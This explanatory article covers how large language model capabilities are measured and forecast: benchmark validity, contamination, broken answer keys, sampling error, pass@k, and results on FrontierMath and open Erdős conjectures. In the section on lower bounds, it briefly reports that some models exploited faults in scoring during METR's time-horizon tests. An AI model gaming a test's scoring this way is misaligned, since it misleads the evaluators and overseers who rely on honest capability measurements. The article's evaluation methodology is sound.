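# Measuring and forecasting what large language models can do

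## Capabilities, test scores and forecasts

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The companies that train them, the governments that regulate them and the investors who pay for them want to know what a model can do and what its successors will do. Researchers try to answer with test scores, formulas that relate a model's errors to the computing power used to train it, combined ratings, and estimates of the length of task a model can complete. These numbers are often precise, but it is less clear what can be concluded from them, and many disputes in the field are about this.

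### How a model gets its abilities

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of a model as a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. Separate software, called a tokenizer, splits the user's text into tokens. A sampling rule, also outside the function, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token, usually with some randomness. The new token is added to the list and the process repeats. Because of the randomness, the same model can give different answers to the same question, which makes it harder to grade.

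Developers build the function in stages. In pretraining they feed it an enormous quantity of text and adjust its parameters (the billions or trillions of numbers inside it) so that it gives more probability to the token that in fact comes next. The measure of error is the loss. Over a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the true next token. A certain and correct prediction adds nothing to the sum. A probability of one quarter adds about 1.39, and a probability of one in a hundred about 4.6. Pretraining loss is this average on text that the model has not met before.

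Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had over 100 expert contributors, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that the largest training runs had probably passed $10^{26}$ operations by late 2025. Pretraining at that scale uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs, such as answers that people prefer or code that passes its tests, and penalises others. Much of the recent progress has come from post-training and from letting models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer.

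Developers have to test a large language model to find out what it can do, because nobody lists its capabilities in advance. The author of a spreadsheet program knows that it can add up a column because she wrote the code for that. The developer of a language model chose the data, the objective and the amount of compute, and the objective in pretraining was only to predict the next token. In post-training, developers choose exercises aimed at particular skills, such as mathematics and programming, but they still have to find out afterwards how far the training generalises to tasks that differ from those in the training data. Inspecting the parameters rarely shows what a model can do, because researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, as Bengio and colleagues report. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that models sometimes have capabilities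 that nobody in the research community has noticed.

### A question about a car wash

In early 2026, a puzzle spread online about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away (50 in the original). They should drive, since the car has to be there, but several leading models recommended walking.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question twenty times with no further instructions, and it failed every time. Giving the model a role as an expert adviser changed nothing. When Jo kept the role and added instructions to write down the situation and the task before proposing an action, the model passed 17 times out of 20, although the instructions contained no new facts about cars. In the 17 correct answers, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car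 wash. In the 3 wrong ones, it had defined the task in terms of the person. When Jo instead supplied the facts (the car is in the driveway, its owner is at home) without the instruction to state the task, the model passed 6 times out of 20.

This pilot study by an independent researcher tested one model on one question, so its exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between 0 and 17 out of 20 is far too large to be luck. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), asked the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same question. The model passed all 100 trials with the short reasoning instructions alone, but 0 of 20 and 6 of 20 when those instructions were inside two versions of a long prompt like those in commercial products.

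Two people could disagree about whether Sonnet 4.6 can solve the car-wash problem, even on the same evidence, because they mean different things by "can". The usual remedy is to distinguish between competence and performance, a distinction cognitive science took from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Performance is what a system did on some occasion, while competence, or capability, is what it is able to do. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out that a system can perform well without the relevant competence or perform badly despite having it. For example, a student might pass an exam by cheating, or know the material but panic and fail. Another student might be unable to do a sum in her head but do it at once with pen and paper, much as a model's performance may depend on whether it writes out its reasoning first. Millière and Rathkopf criticize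 researchers for readily using the distinction to discount a model's successes but seldom using it to discount its failures.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that failures can also result from chance, ambiguous wording or faults in the software that reads the answer, and recommends looking for consistent failure across similar questions before diagnosing anything. Jo encountered a software fault of this kind. The first scoring program looked for the words "walk" and "drive", classed every answer that discussed both as ambiguous, and so reported a pass rate of 0% under every condition.

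It is harder to say what a capability is than to say that it differs from a performance. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried"; they keep the quotation marks because they do not assume that a model is an agent. A more formal attempt, in *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), averages a score $m$ over a range of similar questions $q$ and a range of prompts $p$, and counts the capability as present if

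$$\mathbb{E}_{q,\,p}\,[\,m(q,p)\,] \ge \tau,$$

that is, if the average stays clearly above some baseline $\tau$ and small changes of wording do not upset it. The car wash shows where the difficulty lies. Whether Sonnet 4.6 passes depends almost entirely on which prompts go into the average, and no formula can choose them. Hence the rule for the word from here on: a capability is what a model can do under some stated conditions of prompting, tools, budget and further training. Without the conditions, the claim is incomplete.

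A description of what a model can do has to include how reliably the model does it. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) computes a ceiling, the share of tasks a model solves at least once over repeated attempts, and a floor, the share it solves every time. Suppose a model gets four attempts at each of ten tasks. If it solves nine tasks on every attempt and the tenth on none, the ceiling and floor are both 90%. If it solves each of those nine on only some attempts, the ceiling stays at 90% but the floor drops to zero. The ceiling is the useful figure for someone who can recognise a right answer and discard the others, while someone who wants to leave the model unattended needs the floor.

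### Benchmarks and what surrounds them

Most tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which let researchers compare models. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, is a multiple-choice exam in subjects from genetics to international law, on which random guessing earns 25%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3, the best model when MMLU was published in 2020, scored 43.9%, and that GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, which leaves hardly any room for improvement because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. MMLU is now saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. When this happens, researchers write a harder benchmark, which eventually becomes saturated too.

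A test score measures a model together with its harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying during the test. Many papers call this scaffolding. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, through better prompts, better tools, repeated attempts or further training. Jo's reasoning instructions were a mild example. Elicitation can have a very large effect on serious tests too. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test of computer-security skills on which a second team's harness raised the same model's success rate more than tenfold.

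### From compute to forecasts

People often argue publicly from growth in AI hardware straight to effects on jobs, saying, for example, that models will soon do the work of accountants because companies are building larger data centres. The full argument needs five claims.

1. More training compute gives a lower pretraining loss.
2. A lower loss gives a higher score on some benchmark, say one of accounting questions.
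3. A high score on that benchmark shows that the model has the corresponding capability.
4. A model with that capability can do an accountant's work in a real firm.
5. What has held from one generation of models to the next will go on holding.

All five are empirical, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others. Someone who gave each a probability of 0.8, and took them to be independent, should give the conjunction about one in three. (The conclusion may still be true for some other reason.)

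Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate compute to loss. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so the same small fall could come from slightly better predictions everywhere or from a large improvement at one thing. Some abilities have changed abruptly. Bengio and colleagues cite the addition of large numbers, where performance jumped once researchers prompted models to work step by step, instead of rising gradually as models grew. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* notes cases in which performance follows a U-shaped curve as scale increases. Post-training further weakens the link between loss and ability, since it can raise a benchmark score without changing the base model or its pretraining loss.

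How much a test score reveals about a capability depends on how closely the test matches that capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If the examiner shows him only Yuan vases, his score is evidence of this ability only to the extent that Yuan vases resemble Ming ones. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A language model can also score well for reasons that would not apply to Kevin, for instance because its training data included the questions and their answers.

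Even a sound test of a real capability leaves open how well a model will do real work. Lee observes that benchmark tasks are mostly well-defined, self-contained and easy to check. Office work depends on other people's work, its goals shift, and colleagues may disagree about whether it was done well. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" and cite a study in which an AI agent wrote working code that still needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Barnett and Thiergart, however, think that models may do significantly better in real applications than in controlled tests, because the test tasks may be too narrow or may rule out approaches that the testers never thought of.

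*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out what forecasting the capabilities of future models would require. A forecaster would need to account for every relevant factor that will change between today's models and later ones, and have a sufficiently accurate understanding of how those factors produce capabilities. These requirements are hard to meet. For example, a forecaster who had tracked only pretraining compute would have missed the recent gains from post-training and from longer reasoning at the time of use.

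Some methods skip the steps in the chain that involve compute and loss. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR then plots these estimates against the models' release dates. The later steps in the chain remain, since the tasks come from programming and AI research, and the chart does not measure how many jobs AI systems can displace, as The Indian Express pointed out in an April 2026 feature.

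### At least, at most, and later

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation, separate three questions: what a model can at least do, what it can at most do, and what later models will do. They reach a different conclusion on each. People often treat a single test result as an answer to all three, for example by inferring from a model's failure that it cannot do the task, and therefore that AI will not do it for years.

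Tests are a good way to establish the minimum a model can do. If a model completes a task, and no leaked answer explains the success, then it can do that task under those conditions, but the result may not carry over to other tasks or conditions. A model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same source, but its score is weak evidence of how it will do on questions from elsewhere.

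A claim about the most a model can do covers every prompt, every harness and all the further training that anyone might try. If Jo had stopped after the first twenty trials, the model would have appeared unable to solve the car-wash problem. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has reached its best, so a failed test is not, on its own, strong evidence of inability. They hold that more thorough testing cannot remove this limit. Still, failure after months of skilled effort with further training is better evidence than failure after an afternoon of prompting. Barnett and Thiergart also allow that testers could in principle establish the narrower claim that a particular class of attackers will not get a dangerous result out of a present model, provided the testers are better than the attackers at eliciting capabilities.

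Future models cannot be tested yet, so forecasters have to infer what they will do from current ones. Developers' safety plans have often relied on an easier skill appearing before a dangerous one, as a warning sign that leaves time to react. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the two may be shorter than the interval between tests, or that a single improvement in training may produce both skills at once. Even knowing the exact limits of a current model's capabilities would not help much in predicting its successor's, since the successor will be trained differently.

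## What a benchmark score can and cannot support

If a model scores 80% on a benchmark called "Reasoning", the score shows only that on one occasion, in one harness, the model's answers matched the answer key on four fifths of a fixed list of questions. People who quote the score usually also want to conclude that the model would do about as well on other questions of the same kind, or even that it can reason. That inference fails if the questions are a poor sample of reasoning, if they appeared in its training data, if the answer key is wrong, or if there are so few questions that luck could explain much of the result.

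### From questions to an ability

Many benchmark makers never argue that their test has construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024, all of which introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially revised an old one. Twenty-nine experts answered a fixed set of questions about the papers: what the makers wanted to measure, which tasks they used as a stand-in, how they scored the answers and what they concluded.

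About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were of disputed concepts, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 53% of the papers gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended, and 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. At least 27% of the benchmarks relied in part on questions that were easy to obtain, which can mislead in ways that are hard to notice. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A score on AIME questions would therefore be a poor guide to how well a model handles larger numbers.

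These percentages are less exact than they look. When two reviewers independently read the same paper, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. A paper that offers no argument for validity may still describe a valid test. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to be generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they object when people treat the result as a measure of logical reasoning.

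*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) draws on the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl to explain what would justify inferring an ability from a benchmark score. Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955 that a word like "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place in a web of relations to other abilities and to observable tasks, which they called a nomological network. Freiesleben wants researchers to draw this network before they write any test questions.

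To measure reasoning, a researcher could start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted account of how human mental abilities relate to one another. It divides reasoning into narrower tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or working through a syllogism, and predicts that good reasoners tend to have good working memory. Other research suggests that reasoning is largely unrelated to emotional intelligence. The researcher then builds a benchmark for each narrow task and checks that it agrees with an independently built benchmark of the same task. Anyone who wants to use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms also has to check that they predict success with tax forms. A weighted average of the task scores becomes the reasoning score. Finally, the researcher computes this score for many models and checks that it correlates with working-memory scores but not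 with emotional intelligence.

Freiesleben prefers this to two rival accounts. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the ability really exists in the test-taker and causes the scores. No one can show this yet for language models, since researchers who look inside them have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks like addition. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of the scores. Freiesleben thinks this doesn't settle what "reasoning" means.

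Some studies suggest that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which the human theory does not predict. Either the tests are bad or the theory does not fit language models, and the data alone are not enough to tell which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first. But he admits that revising the network changes what "reasoning" means, so a researcher who keeps revising until everything fits has shown that certain scores go together, but may no longer be talking about what the public calls reasoning. Positive correlations are also easy to find, because newer models tend to beat older ones at almost everything, so a theory faces a harder test when it predicts that two scores will not correlate.

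Freiesleben's procedure sets a minimum that most benchmarks fall far short of. Only 35% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed even compared their results with another benchmark of a similar ability. Until someone has carried out the procedure for a benchmark, it is safer to say that a model does the task ("solves syllogisms") than that it has the ability.

### Questions the model has already seen

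Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data, pushes scores up. Let $p$ be the model's success rate on fresh questions and $c$ the share of the benchmark that it has memorised. If it gets all the memorised questions right,

$$\text{score} = c + (1-c)\,p.$$

A model that would score 60% on fresh questions scores 68% if it has memorised a fifth of the test questions. The gain is $c(1-p)$, where $c$ is the fraction memorised and $p$ is the model's accuracy on fresh questions, so the same amount of memorisation raises a weak model's score more than a strong one's.

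The obvious check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls. Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K in 2024, with a set called GSM1k. Bean and colleagues report that models do significantly worse on a fresh set of similar questions, and they think contamination is the likely cause. A drop could also mean that the new questions are slightly harder, so the two sets need to be closely matched in difficulty. Altering the old questions is another option, but it has its own problems. Bean and colleagues add that a widely used benchmark can become less useful even if its questions never leak. Researchers keep the techniques that raise the score, and over the years those techniques come to suit that test in particular.

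The coding benchmark SWE-bench provides more direct evidence. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the problem was fixed, and has to write a fix. Its answer counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of these tasks and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress.

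OpenAI, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), then tried to find out how much of the benchmark the models had memorized. For each task, GPT-5 was given the task, the tests and the original human-written fix, and had up to 15 turns to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview for task details. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three tested models reproduced details of some tasks that they could hardly have guessed. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the fix, including the line numbers.

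This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks. It is less clear how much that exposure raised their scores. OpenAI says that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but does not say how many points this adds.

The usual protection is to keep the questions secret. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, has several hundred hard mathematics problems, almost all of them unpublished. However, OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to part of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares results on the problems OpenAI had with results on those it did not. On Tier 4, the hardest level, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 it did not, the opposite of what a leak would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Epoch found neither difference statistically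 significant. That is mildly reassuring, but groups of 28 and 20 problems are too small to rule out a modest leak.

### Questions with the wrong answer key

A faulty question usually pushes scores down. If a share $f$ of the questions reject correct answers, a model that would otherwise succeed at a rate $p$ gets

$$\text{score} = (1-f)\,p,$$

and nobody can honestly score above $1-f$.

In the same study of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs and gave each to at least six experienced engineers. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the task never mentioned. For example, one task asks for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of code, and its hidden tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`. A programmer who solves the problem but gives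 the function another name fails. Another task describes one bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also cover two others.

Fifty-nine per cent of 138 is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. If all of them are effectively impossible, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score about 84%. The best models' scores had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months, and progress may have seemed to slow at least partly because they were nearing that ceiling.

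The two kinds of flaw also interact. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Near the top of the score range, remembering what the original programmers did can therefore earn a model points that skill at fixing bugs alone cannot. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

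The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI picked, which a strong model often failed, so it is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. Unfair tests would be more common among those tasks. Tests that are too lenient would mostly be found among the tasks that models pass, which OpenAI left out.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these as broken, and human engineers working separately confirmed 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

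A little arithmetic shows that the faults in SWE-bench Pro cannot all push scores down. If 30% of the tasks are broken, then a model with 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound one. Some of those passes probably come from tests that check too little and let an incomplete fix through, which the engineers named as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. So the error in the score has no known sign. (Nor would a pass on sound tests show that a project's maintainers would accept the code.)

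FrontierMath had similar trouble, even though experts wrote its problems. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out a month later. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the errors affected 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the original 50 and removed 7.

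### How much of a score is luck

Tier 4 now has 43 problems. Suppose a model solves 80% of them, and treat the 43 as a random draw from a large pool of similar problems. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score on such a draw and the score on the whole pool, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{43}} \approx 0.061,$$

or about 6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so the model's success rate on the pool could plausibly be anything from 68% to 92%. With 500 questions the interval shrinks to about 3.5 points either way. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

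Even this interval is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the questions were drawn at random, and only 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling. When experts write the questions, the interval accounts for chance variation in which questions were chosen, but not for bias in what the experts chose to write about. Someone who cares only about these 43 problems can ignore the sampling of questions, but still has to allow for the model answering differently from one run to the next.

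Comparisons between two models on the same questions are somewhat easier, because the questions that both solve or both fail drop out. If two equally good models differ on $k$ problems, each of those problems is a coin toss, and the probability that the same model solves all $k$ is $2 \times (1/2)^k$. That is 6% for five problems and 3% for six. On Tier 4, the smallest lead that can meet the usual 5% standard is therefore six problems, or 14 points, and it does so only if the other model solves no problem that the leading model fails.

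Published leads are often much smaller. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* post reported a new record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, which solved one more problem than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and noted that the lead was not statistically significant.

### Rankings and absolute scores

Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of this and reply that people mainly use scores to compare models. If the grading rejects every correct answer on a share $f$ of the questions, models A and B score $(1-f)p_A$ and $(1-f)p_B$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are their accuracies on the remaining questions. Both scores are too low, but the better model still scores higher. The only harm to the comparison is that the gap shrinks, so a tester needs more questions to detect it.

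The correction of FrontierMath tested this defence. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked similarly on the corrected problems but all scored higher. The old version was therefore about as good for choosing the best model for mathematics, but its scores understated the fraction of such problems that AI could solve.

The defence depends on the flaws affecting all models equally, which is plausible for a wrong answer key on secret problems but much less so for contamination. By the formula above, a model that solves 60% of fresh questions and has memorised 30% of the benchmark scores 72%, which puts it ahead of a model that solves 70% of fresh questions and has memorised nothing. A grader that misreads one model's answer format more often than another's would also distort the ranking. OpenAI did not publish a re-ranking on the sound tasks for either coding benchmark,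 so nobody can tell from its audits whether the order of models held up.

Some decisions also require the absolute score. OpenAI uses test results in its Preparedness Framework to help decide what safeguards a model needs. That decision depends on whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, which can't be determined just from knowing that it beats last year's model.

### The saturation of FrontierMath Tier 4

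A benchmark can't separate the best models once they solve nearly every problem, which happened on FrontierMath Tier 4 within fourteen months. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Epoch's page of sample problems had suggested that some might resist AI for decades. By January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of 48, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%. On the corrected set, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September.

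The 5% and 97.6% scores come from different versions of the test, so one should not simply subtract them, but the correction cannot explain the rise. The audit left 31 of the 50 original problems unchanged, and at most two of those are public, so at least 29 are among the 41 private problems on which Epoch reports scores. Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40 of the 41, including at least 28 of the unchanged ones. The best model at launch had solved two or three problems in all. By contrast, some unknown part of the jump from 38% to 88%, which also spans the correction, comes from better answer keys.

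量子位 (QbitAI) reports that Epoch has declared the tier saturated because every problem now has at least one correct AI solution. That solution can come from any model on any attempt. This is the "ceiling" described in the previous section, and Astra could still miss a problem on a given run.

Astra answered 40 of 41 problems correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to just under 100%. The simple formula is unreliable for scores this close to 100%, so this interval comes from a better approximation. Claude Fable 5's score of 90.2% in QbitAI's September figures falls within that interval. A successor to Astra that was far better at mathematics could answer at most one more problem correctly.

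It is harder to say what the 97.6% shows about Astra, because the model submits a short program that returns the answer, a computer checks that answer, and nobody grades a proof. *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*, a 2024 Live Science article on the first results, reports a warning from FrontierMath's creators that a few simple simulations had been enough for an accurate guess on one problem, though they expected such guessing to fail on most. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. His account is good evidence of how Astra solved that problem, but not of how it solved the others.

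Tier 4 problems also differ from research because the author of each one already knew the answer. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A system solves one by proving or disproving it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem.

Within weeks, the same model scored 98% on one mathematics benchmark and 3% on another. Neither score measures its overall ability at mathematics. The low score is partly due to selection, because Bloom chose interesting and difficult conjectures from those on a list that human mathematicians, and by then AI systems too, had left unsolved. It also isn't the most that AI has done with open problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes OpenAI's claims in October 2026 to have proved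 the Kakeya conjecture and settled part of a mathematical physics problem that carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI has not released the second proof, which runs to 1,147 pages.

Announcements like these can show that a system did something remarkable once, if the proofs hold. They leave out how many problems the company tried and what the failures cost. Adamczewski and Bloom gave every system the same problems and budget, and counted the failures. Testing of this kind is the strongest reason to keep building benchmarks. Their 3% result applies to a budget of $300 a problem, and a larger budget might well raise it.

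## Lower and upper bounds on what a model can do

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 open Erdős conjectures (3%) in the scored run. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave the same pre-release model further attempts, some with more money, and its total rose to 5. The five proofs show that Astra can resolve at least those conjectures under those conditions, which is a lower bound. The 63 failures give an upper bound only to the extent that the testers elicited the model's abilities well.

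### What a success has to rule out

A success counts only if the model neither exploited a fault in the scoring, as some models have in METR's time-horizon tests, nor remembered the answer. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against both. Astra wrote its proofs in Lean, in a container with no internet access. A checker called Comparator then compiled each submission in a sandbox, confirmed that it proved exactly the stated conjecture or its negation from Lean's standard axioms, and rechecked the whole proof with Lean's kernel, the core program that verifies every step. Nobody knew a solution to any of the conjectures as of August 2026, so Astra could not have memorised one.

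Software cannot confirm that the Lean statement expresses the question mathematicians were asking, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about ten results OpenAI announced in August 2026, so a mathematician has to read the statement. People can also misdescribe what a model did. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, whose website lists the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found solutions he had not known about in existing papers. This was a success at literature search and gave no lower bound on GPT-5's ability to prove new theorems.

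A model's successes set a lower bound on what it can do, regardless of how many other attempts failed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI also tried other major problems with Astra and failed, but those failures don't weaken the proofs Astra did find. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes AI's contributions to research mathematics as an "existence proof" for this reason.

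### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let $p$ be the probability that a model solves a given problem on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, then

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost always fail if it is tested only once. Over 100 attempts, it succeeds at least once with probability $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. Pass@k is the share of a benchmark's problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

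Now suppose that all $n$ attempts fail. If the success rate is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the failures leave open at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 failures in 100 attempts, the upper bound on a model's success rate is about 3%, so a tester cannot rule out a rate of 2%. A model with that rate would probably succeed at least once in another 100 attempts. To show that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds, the tester needs about three million failures without a success. Rates this low matter when millions of people will use the model and a single success would be dangerous.

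These formulas apply to one problem at a time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, write the score for a whole benchmark of $N$ problems as an average over problems with different success rates $p_i$:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

Two models that each succeed on 2% of all attempts across a benchmark can solve different shares of its problems when given more attempts. A model with a 2% chance on every problem will solve about 87% of them if it gets 100 attempts at each. A model that always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the rest will still solve only 2%.

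Astra's results on the Erdős set look more like the second case. Astra disproved conjecture 74 in all six attempts and proved conjecture 126 in all four. If it had a 3% chance per attempt on every conjecture, the probability of six successes in six attempts would be less than one in a billion. It proved conjectures 548 and 571 once each in three attempts, so a single attempt at either could easily have failed.

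Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra between two and five attempts at each of 56 of the 63 conjectures it never solved. The $3/n$ shortcut is too crude for so few attempts, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 78% after two failures, 53% after four and 45% after five. Four failures on a conjecture are therefore statistically compatible with an even chance of success on the next attempt. Few mathematicians would put Astra's chances that high, but they would base that judgment on the difficulty of the conjectures, because four failures are such weak evidence.

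### Money, prompts, tools and training

In the scored run, Astra got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It succeeded on two, spending $218 on conjecture 74 and $247 on conjecture 126. The other 66 attempts reached the spending limit without a verified proof, so they show only that Astra had not finished by then. Some of the successes in the additional attempts cost more than $300: $363 for conjecture 548, $617 for 571, and $1,384 for a disproof of conjecture 1, which Erdős first posed in 1931. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the scored run.

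Even the $300 limit was inexact. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom used those of an older model, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that hit the limit had therefore cost $545 to $572. To correct for this, they counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices. This excluded another disproof of conjecture 1, which came from the scored run and had cost $405. But during the run, Astra's budget tool had shown much more money left than there was, and Astra might have worked differently with the right figure.

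Astra could also fail after finding the right argument, because it still had to write that argument in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an example of how much work this can take. When an OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, its ordinary proof took 18 pages, while a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines formalized a known result that the 18-page proof could cite but the Lean library lacked. In principle, a conjecture might also be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, in which case no system could solve it.

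By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's page for the benchmark. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. These solutions do not show that Astra could have solved the same conjectures, since the other models or people may have had much larger budgets. But they did show, within two months, that the failures in August did not mean these problems were beyond AI.

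Sometimes a model can do something, but nobody knows because nobody has asked it to. One of the ten results OpenAI announced for Astra was that non-sofic groups exist, which had been an open question in group theory. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a report that two models already on the market, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, then proved the same result in their ordinary chat interfaces. If so, they may have been able to prove it before anyone asked. But the people who asked had the advantage of knowing which of many open problems was worth trying, and that it had an answer.

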